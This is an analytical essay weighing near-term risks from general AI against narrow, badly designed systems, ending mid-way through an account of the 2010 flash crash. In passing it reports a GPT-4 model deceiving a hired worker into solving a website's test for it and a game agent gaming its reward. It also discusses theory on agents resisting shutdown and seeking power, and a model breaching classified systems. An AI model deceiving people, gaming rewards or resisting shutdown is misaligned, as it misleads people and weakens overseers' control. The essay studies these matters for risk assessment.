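# Whether general AI or narrow, poorly designed systems pose the larger near-term risk

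## What is being compared: narrow systems, general systems and near-term risk

Near-term AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence could do over the next few years, roughly to the end of 2031. Researchers and commentators disagree about which systems pose most of it. Some point to general systems, which can plan and act across many fields. Others point to narrow systems that already trade shares, rank news and help run power grids, and that do damage when their makers specify, test or supervise them badly.

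Concern about narrow systems predates chatbots. In 2013 the journalist George Dvorsky argued in Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* that disaster could come well before any human-like AI. He thought software that matched or beat people in one field but had no ability outside it could knock out an electric grid, damage a nuclear plant, cause an economic collapse or misdirect vehicles. He worried more about such software's speed than its power, because the damage might be over before anyone understood that it had begun.

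Dvorsky's evidence was varied. In November 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Morris, released a program to measure the size of the internet, and it copied itself onto thousands of computers and disrupted them for days. Share-trading programs were making as many as 500 transactions a second. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, answered "Toronto" in a category called "U.S. Cities", and its lead researcher could not say why it got particular questions right or wrong. None of this amounted to a catastrophe, but Dvorsky expected narrow systems to cause the first real one by the 2040s, if not sooner. He thought people would manage to contain it, "but just barely", and that a general AI that improved itself would later end human control. Today general systems are in wide use alongside narrow ones, so anyone who sets priorities has to weigh both risks over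 the same few years.

### Narrow, general and in between

A narrow system, such as a weather model, is software for one task or a small set of tasks. It may learn from data or follow fixed rules. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The main examples are large language models such as GPT and Claude, the programs behind chatbots. Forecasting has used both kinds. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that computers have long made predictions in single fields such as the weather, but the newer forecasting programs run on language models, which read the news and answer questions about almost anything. On 5 September 2026, one of these programs won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, against hundreds of entrants.

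An agent is a general-purpose model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal. For example, a chatbot can suggest what might be wrong with a piece of code, while an agent can search the files, edit the faulty one, run the tests and try again if they fail.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. People disagree about whether any current system qualifies, because definitions differ on how many tasks a system must perform and how well.

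The difference between narrow and general systems is a matter of degree. The machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, gave chess as a typical narrow task but also included "some classes of problems like Atari games". A program that can learn several different games is already less narrow than a chess engine. Ten years later, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) still classed GPT-4 and Claude as narrow systems, and argued that even a dire failure would therefore stay within one domain. That argument no longer holds if the same models are classed as general-purpose because they write code, summarise contracts and plan holidays. A company can also confine a general-purpose model to a single job, such as answering a bank's customers. The model then does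 narrow work but keeps abilities that the bank never asked for and may never have tested.

The debate about AI risk included software with fixed rules from early on, such as Dvorsky's trading scripts and the Morris worm, which followed instructions that a person had written. The argument for including such software is that the harm does not depend on learning. A rule that sells shares faster than anyone can object does the same damage whether a programmer wrote it or a training process produced it, and limits, testing and an off switch help in either case. The objection is that including it biases the comparison toward narrow systems. If every software fault counts as an AI failure, narrow systems will have done the most harm almost by definition, because the world contains so much ordinary software. A reasonable limit is to include fixed-rule software only where it makes and carries out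 decisions that people used to make, and to record which cases involved no learning.

### Breadth and design

The contrast between general AI and narrow, poorly designed systems combines two distinctions. The first is how broad a system's abilities are, and the second is whether it does harm because someone built it badly or while working exactly as built.

A design failure is harm that comes from a wrong objective, missing limits, poor testing or poor supervision, however capable the system is. Krakovna's example is an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. This was also misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what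 its makers or users intended. In misuse, a person does harm with a system that works as built. The two distinctions give four combinations.

| | Badly designed | Working as built |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow system** | In an example from Brookings, a program that earns points in a racing game circles to collect them instead of heading for the finish | In an example from Gizmodo, the United States uses the Stuxnet virus to get into the control software of Iranian nuclear centrifuges |
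| **General-purpose model or agent** | In another example from Brookings, GPT-4 poses as a person with poor eyesight so that a hired worker will pass a website's test for it | A criminal gets a language model to write working code for a break-in |

The usual wording of the question compares all general systems with only the poorly designed narrow ones. This leaves out the misuse of well-designed narrow tools, and it means a badly supervised agent can count as evidence for either side.

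When a racing program goes in circles to collect points, its developers can find the faulty objective and rewrite it. But Krakovna argued that a general system might understand human values perfectly and still not adopt them, much as people understand what evolution favoured in their ancestors and eat sugar anyway. If she is right, some failures of general systems would happen even with competent engineering, so it would be wrong to blame them on poor design.

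### Three ways to rank a risk

In the simplest treatment, risk is probability multiplied by harm, and the product is the expected loss. Even with that definition settled, people can rank the same systems differently. Take three invented cases:

- A trading program loses $100 million every year, without fail.
- A biological design tool has never hurt anyone, but each year carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster.
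- A family of agents does $1 million of damage this year, and the figure quadruples annually.

The trading program ranks first by harm already done, and the biological tool ranks last. The biological tool ranks first by worst plausible outcome. The agents rank first by trend, because their losses reach $256 million in the fifth year, well above the trading program's. The trading program has the largest expected loss over all five years, at $500 million, compared with $341 million for the agents and $50 million for the biological tool.

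The result of that last calculation depends heavily on the probability of the biological disaster. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year instead of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss rises from $10 million a year to $1 billion and far exceeds everything else in the comparison. Experience would hardly help to show which figure is right, because even at 1 in 1,000 there is a better than 99 per cent chance that five years pass without the disaster. People who agree on every recorded incident can therefore still disagree by a factor of a hundred about tail risk, the part of expected loss that comes from very unlikely and very large events.

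### How "near-term" changed the question

In debates around 2015, narrow AI was the near-term concern and general AI the long-term one. Krakovna reported that many experts expected general AI later in the century, "with median estimates around 2050". Seth Baum (2016), a columnist for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a field split over superintelligence, meaning a computer smarter than people across a wide range of domains. One camp wanted immediate action because the catastrophe could be so large, even though superintelligence might be "decades or centuries away". The other preferred to work on existing problems such as biased decisions, violence by military robots and injuries from self-driving cars. Baum thought the dispute unnecessary because both kinds of risk call for research on preventing side effects, whether a drone kills civilians or a superintelligence attacks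 people in pursuit of some stock-market goal. Nobody in that exchange had to consider whether general systems might be the more urgent problem of the next five years.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* reported in November 2026 that the leading models were already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, and had formidable cybersecurity skills. There is also evidence that they speed up AI research, and the debate is now about how much. As recently as July 2025, Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing such research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

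That argument centres on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research group that measures what AI systems can do, and four of its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still control the work.

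The finding is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. OpenAI then released richer data on its own models, and Mother Jones notes that these data showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam criticizes benchmarks in general, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark trends imply. He finds that the gap is growing.

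Forecasts of AGI diverge widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), conducted between 20 April and 11 May. The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplied by the 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100, the expert figures imply very roughly a 20 per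 cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

Krakovna gave the same date, 2050, eleven years earlier, though the definitions differ and the match may mean little. The panel may also underestimate the pace of progress, at least in software. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete programming tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

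The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that can be worked through by hand. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer, so that *u* − 1 is the gain. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is now 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to *u* = 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

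The date depends a good deal on the inputs. A doubling time of three and a half months, which the project derives from Anthropic's staff surveys, moves it up to late 2027. Starting instead from *u* = 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, delays it to the spring of 2029. Brendan Halstead, who distrusts the full model's confidence, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

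After METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They read METR's report as implying that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which had less than a 4 per cent chance under even their most aggressive model in August. This large revision depends on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now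 expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said five to ten years, and he concedes that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments pay attention.

The 2050 and 2027 forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. An automated coder is far less capable than AGI. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to allow for whatever governments and companies might do, and answered six months before METR's report. But AI that can do all white-collar work is close to the Institute's own definition, and differences in wording can't explain the gap between a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 and roughly 20 per cent by 2039. The forecasters also disagree about what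 will happen, particularly how far AI will accelerate its own development.

These dates matter for the risk from AGI up to 2031, but much less for the risk from general-purpose models and agents already in use. Relatedly, Krakovna argued in 2015 that general AI would be dangerous even if an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, were impossible. One of her reasons was that a general system would be hard to contain, because with internet access it could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, and many researchers would skip the inconvenient precautions. Someone who accepts the Institute's median of 2050 can therefore still rank general systems as the larger danger of the next five years.

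## The arguments for each ranking

People who consider narrow systems the larger risk usually point to harm that is already happening, and many add that talk of catastrophe distracts from it. Those more worried about general AI argue that it could cause irreversible harm. A few researchers reject the choice because they think ordinary harms could build up until they cause a catastrophe.

### Harm that is already happening

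The case for starting with today's limited systems has three premises:

1. Software with little ability already makes decisions about millions of people, such as who gets a loan, a welfare payment or bail.
2. Some of this software is so badly designed that it does serious harm.
3. Harm that is certainly happening should come before harm that may never happen.

Those who rank narrow, poorly designed systems first argue that these systems are already doing harm. In his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos complained that people feared smart computers taking over the world when stupid ones were already running it. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, argued in the New York Times in June 2016 that a superintelligent predator might be the biggest threat to the affluent white men who led the debate, but that other people already faced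 threats. One of her examples was software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica had found that it wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones.

An editorial in *Nature* took the same side in June 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports similar views from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and from Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wanted attention on misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

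In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly whatever the tools can do. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits and monitoring. If they are right, a sudden catastrophe is less likely and present harm deserves more attention. But that wouldn't show that narrow systems are the main source of present harm, since a company can deploy a general-purpose model just as carelessly.

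Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a system needs little ability to do harm on a large scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. Their entitlement depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only an annual total. When someone did not supply payslips, the software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

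Suppose a shop worker earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims a benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The software averages her income over the whole year, which gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real one), the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 each fortnight, and the government bills her for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

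The method works for someone with a steady wage, so the false debts fell mostly on people with casual or seasonal work. They also had to prove the debts wrong, sometimes with years-old payslips. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Two mothers later told a royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after learning of their debts.

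Robodebt involved no machine learning. The fault was one line of arithmetic, so better software would have sent the same bills if officials had given it the same rule. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averages, so poor supervision did as much damage as poor design. The scheme still falls within the limit suggested earlier for fixed-rule software, because the program took over a judgement that staff used to make.

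There is good evidence that limited software has power over people and that its misuse does serious harm. The premise that harm that is certain should come first is much weaker. Taken literally, it would rule out preparing for a pandemic until one began. Its defenders presumably mean that catastrophe is too unlikely to matter over the next few years, but that is a claim about probability, and cases like Robodebt, however many there are, are not evidence for it.

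Some critics argue that poor design and bad judgement explain the dangers of advanced AI too. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "Argument from Human Frailty". It holds that AI threatens humanity only when people are reckless, ignorant or malicious. Since there are already good reasons to work on those failings, there is little need to spend money on superintelligence. They reply that people may have to study the potential catastrophes to learn which failings matter. They add that if careless delegation to an AI and poor communication between research teams both count as human frailty, then every technological accident comes from human frailty, and the argument no longer helps anyone choose what to do. Similarly, "poor design" explains Robodebt because people can identify the faulty rule and the missing check, but it explains very little if it covers any system that turns out badly.

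### Harm that nobody could undo

The argument for ranking general systems first is that people might not be able to recover from their failures. When a narrow system fails, people can usually switch it off, pay compensation and rewrite the rule, as Australia eventually did. A general system that plans across many fields might be able to prevent such repairs. A disaster that ended humanity would also leave no later chance to put things right, so on this argument it outweighs any number of harms that people survive. General systems therefore come first even if the disaster is unlikely.

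The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued since 2002 that people might give a superintelligent machine a mistaken goal that leads it to destroy them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's best-known example is a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours to run more trials. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on modern AI, share the concern. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites an interview in which Hinton distinguished his worries from Gebru's, saying hers were not "existentially serious". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most extreme position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers produce modern AI through training instead of designing it, cannot choose the goals it ends up with, and would lose any conflict with something much smarter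 than themselves.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatures show that the fear is common among people who know the technology well. But the statement gives no probability or date and does not mention general systems, so someone who mainly feared a specialised biological tool could also have signed it.

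Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has broken the argument into steps that people can dispute one at a time. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets them out as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents that pursue what people want will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
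4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost power altogether.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Carlsmith makes each of the six claims conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each had an 80 per cent chance, the catastrophe would have a 26 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, the figure falls below 2 per cent. Even 2 per cent would be an enormous risk, but Carlsmith's deadline is nearly forty years after the period considered here ends. Someone who accepts all six claims would still have to expect general AI soon to conclude that it poses the larger risk before 2031.

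Thorstad, also a philosopher, disputes the claim that misaligned agents will seek power. The usual defence is "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all want it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful. But he points out that money is useful to him too, and he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires agents to want power so much that they would accept the permanent defeat of humanity to get it, and Thorstad finds no argument that establishes this.

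One attempt to establish it is a 2021 mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, under certain conditions, most possible goals favour actions that keep options open. In a simplified version, an agent can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and then settle in one of two other states. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. The off state gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, a patient agent does better by staying on. So two-thirds of the possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, only because there are more ways to stay on than to be off.

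Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the off state with, say, ten harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways. The agent can move among these states but never leave them. There are now twelve states, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland five times out of six. By Turner's style of counting, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, so engineers would have an easy way to make them safe. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see ten ways of counting sheep as much the same as being off, then counting states is a poor guide to what the agent would do. An agent acts on the goals it has, regardless of how many other possible goals would have led it to act differently.

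This is a good objection to the theorem, but it shows only that the case for catastrophe is unproven, not that the probability is low. A risk this severe could deserve priority even at a low probability. Thorstad's evidence that real systems would behave better than the literal-minded machine in Russell's example is also thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give people tumours to speed up a cancer cure, and it refused for the right moral reasons. But a refusal in a conversation is weak evidence about how an agent will behave when it has tools, a long task and a strong incentive to finish.

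Other sceptics reject the idea of runaway intelligence itself. By July 2026 a computing veteran had argued in Persuasion, an online magazine, that intelligence is too much a matter of judgement to measure on one scale. He compared AI that writes code to successive programming languages that each made programming easier, and he expected self-improvement to level off, as almost every real process does. Even if he is right, this doesn't answer the argument from severity, because, as Krakovna argued, a general system could be dangerous without runaway self-improvement. He also took comfort from the "thinking" that chatbots display, but the model generates that text, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

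A more practical objection is that people will have many chances to stop. In 2019 Steven Pinker advised anyone who feared a doomsday computer not to build one, and he returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Others have pointed out that even a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without human labor. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, expected people to notice the danger and turn the computers off, but by 2023 he was warning of existential risk, chiefly from malicious use.

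Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these chances to stop would come too late. A superintelligence could earn money on the markets, persuade people to help it and find its own resources. Their argument assumes that it would be very capable from the start, which is part of what the two sides dispute. The safest time to stop would be before anyone builds such a system, but every company and government able to build one would have to choose to stop.

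The Trump administration's change of mind about AI regulation in 2026 had little to do with these philosophical disputes. It came into office with advisers who opposed any regulation of AI. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at breaking into computer systems that only a handful of organisations would get it. In June Senator Mark Warner told a committee that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model had got into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Experts later added caveats. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* reported that the White House had nevertheless come to believe that AI needs regulation, although its policy was chaotic and nobody knew who had the final say.

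The officials changed their position because a general-purpose model already had a dangerous ability. This gives some support to ranking general systems first, but it is evidence of serious cyber risk, not of extinction. It also weakens present harm as a reason to rank narrow systems first, since Domingos and Crawford wrote before general systems were in wide use.

### Ordinary harms that add up

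Kasirzadeh challenges the idea that only a very powerful system could cause a catastrophe. She calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends or permanently cripples humanity. In her alternative, "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a moderate shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She argues that societies can absorb only so much damage and that many separate AI systems are using up that capacity. Systems that could not threaten humanity individually could therefore do so together. She compares this to the way individually trivial emissions add up to climate change.

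Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI assistants and fake media have ruined public debate, networked household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. Protests and riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Hospitals and communications begin to fail. With every government busy at home, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and recovery may become impossible.

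Some evidence supports cascades of this kind inside a single network. Kasirzadeh cites research on how one power station's failure can spread through a grid and how a small trading error can set off a chain of automated orders. No comparable evidence supports the later steps from falling markets to riots, or from riots to wars that destroy civilisation. She acknowledges in a footnote that researchers still have to model these interactions and test the models against historical data.

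The scenario is also poor evidence for the danger of narrow systems. It depends on capable AI agents in much of domestic and industrial life, automated hackers and an economy that has lost a large share of its jobs. The collapse starts with a coordinated attack on three continents, which is more than a moderate shock. The events also take place nine years after the near-term window closes. The scenario is better evidence against assessing systems one at a time than for ranking narrow systems above general ones.

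Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without bringing humanity down by saying that the modern world is much more connected, and she gives the global spread of COVID-19 as an example. But the pandemic is evidence for both sides, because the disruption reached almost everywhere and most economies then recovered. Connections also let help spread, so her argument needs some reason to expect damage to spread faster.

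*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes a more modest version of the argument. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with, without itself destroying humanity. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push them to use nuclear or biological weapons. The paper looks for ways existing AI could also be a risk factor, without any need for AGI.

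One of its causal chains runs from social media to a pandemic:

- Platforms use AI to recommend whatever keeps people engaged, and this favours posts that make them angry or afraid. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a good deal of research for this step, though how much it changes users is a separate dispute.
- Divided users spread more false information, and organised campaigns exploit them. In 2016 a Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, used Facebook's recommendations to build large groups of like-minded people and prepare them for disinformation. That is good evidence of an attempt, but it does not show how many people changed their minds.
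- Voters lose trust in politics, and politicians stop compromising. This is plausible, but polarisation has many causes and the paper does not isolate the share due to AI.
- When a disease spreads, fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines. False claims about COVID-19 certainly circulated widely on social media. The paper does not estimate how many infections or deaths they caused.
- A far deadlier disease then does permanent damage to humanity because the response was too weak. Nobody has observed this, and it rests entirely on inference.

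The evidence is strongest for the first steps in the chain, and there is none for the last step, to existential risk. The effect may also weaken at every step. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of such links suggests that AI's effect on relations between states deserves special attention, because it bears on five of the six sources of risk they consider, but they describe their conclusions as "highly uncertain". The number of links also doesn't show how much each one matters. Few of the links are quantified, and one of those is among the least alarming. They report that training a single language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

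Despite these gaps, the idea of a risk factor allows both kinds of harm to be compared on the same scale. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war over some period is 1 in 100, and AI-driven disinformation raises it by a tenth, adding a risk of 1 in 1,000. An advanced system with a direct 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an equal disaster would add the same risk. Nobody knows the real figures, but someone who ranks general systems first because of their worst outcomes has to show that they add more risk than this indirect route, rather than assume that ordinary harms won't lead to catastrophe.

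The ranking would affect what governments do. For a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules. She recommends addressing accumulating harm through many bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. She thinks governments can do both, but that may be harder when the two have to share a budget.

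### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), quotes a *Nature* editorial's advice to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial compares such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. It also objects that a small group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion.

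Swoboda and colleagues turn this and similar articles into a formal argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today. It is supposed to do this in four ways: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not yet exist.

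Even if warnings about general AI do distract people from narrow systems, this does not show that narrow systems are more dangerous, because a warning can be distracting and still be true. The argument is about how people should divide their attention, and it needs a separate argument, such as the one from present harm, to show that they are dividing it badly.

The best experimental evidence on whether the distraction happens comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2025 they published three online survey experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with 10,800 participants in total from the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its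 immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

In one experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them much more than extinction did. If worrying about one risk made people worry less about the other, an experiment of this size had a good chance of detecting it.

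A person can worry more about both kinds of risk at once, but a regulator cannot send the same inspector to check a welfare algorithm and a new language model on the same day, and a parliament has a fixed number of hours for debate. A survey taken just after people read some headlines cannot show how years of such coverage affect budgets, laws and the choices of the few officials who make them. To find that out, researchers would have to follow grants, staff and bills over time and compare them with what would otherwise have happened.

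Swoboda and colleagues look at policy and find little sign of the four effects. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT's popularity explains both the investment and fears about AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could prove just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. Google searches about AI ethics rose or held steady while existential risk was in the news.

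These examples count against any claim that concern about existential risk had pushed present harm off the agenda. They are weaker evidence that it displaced no attention at all, because attention to present harm might have grown faster without it. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible and that the two concerns can call for different work. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to stop a superintelligence. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in the development of powerful AI. The analysis shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but the same test from someone with less at stake would be useful.

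The claim that something else should take priority is older than the *Nature* editorial. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a catalogue of sceptics' arguments by two of their opponents, includes the comparison between worrying about dangerous AI and worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It quotes the reply that people are already spending huge sums on more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also reject the assumption of scarcity behind such arguments, since work on safety can help with both present and future problems. Some work, such as testing and monitoring, does help with both, but money is scarce, and a research group that studies superintelligence is not auditing welfare software.

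Price, a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres that study such risks, objects to the editorial on different grounds. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the figure nearer 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the species, Price suggests the risk in commercial aviation as a very rough upper limit. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, which is a risk of around 1 in 10 million per flight. At that probability, a disaster that put eight billion lives at stake would have an expected toll of 800 deaths.

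Price concludes that someone who warns of catastrophe only has to show that the risk is not negligible, while someone who dismisses the warning has to be almost certain. The obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price responds by relying on experts, and he notes that serious researchers in the field give probabilities that are far from tiny.

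Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, is not persuaded by these experts. He grants that the insiders who warn of doom believe what they say and are not just marketing their products. But he thinks their sincerity is no reason to agree with them, because almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the same intellectual movement, the Rationalists. If a thousand people learned to reason about AI from the same few writers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of a thousand people who reached the same view independently. This objection weakens the experts' testimony, but to put the risk below Price's threshold, a critic would need to be confident that the whole group is wrong by a factor of many thousands, and a shared background does not justify that much confidence.

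Price's rule sets the point at which people should take a danger seriously, but does not rank the dangers that pass that point. It applies equally to a narrow system that could cause a catastrophe, such as a faulty missile-warning computer.

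## Automated trading: the crash of May 2010 and Knight Capital's loss in 2012

Dvorsky warned in 2013 that narrow software could cause an economic collapse. Financial markets had already had two failures of the kind he feared. In May 2010, trading programs helped drive American share prices down and back up again within about half an hour. In August 2012, a single broker, Knight Capital, lost $460 million after a faulty software update. The main programs in both events followed fixed rules, and investigators have reconstructed what they did in great detail.

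### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed now. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In May 2010 one contract covered about $55,000 worth of shares. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall in prices can sell E-minis and keep the shares. If the index then drops by 10 per cent, the investor loses $410 million on a $4.1 billion holding and gains about as much on the futures.

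That sale needs a buyer. Long-term investors may not want to buy at that moment, so market makers buy from anyone in a hurry to sell, hold the contracts briefly and sell them on for slightly more. High-frequency traders do something similar by computer in fractions of a second. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much, which depends on how many orders are waiting near the current price.

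The official account is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the American regulators for futures and shares. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote it at length. In New York time, the afternoon went as follows:

- By mid-afternoon, bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets and sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the CFTC's commissioners.
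- At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares that it owned. No trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in a day since the start of the year. An unnamed source told the Associated Press that the company was Waddell & Reed, as PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010) relates.
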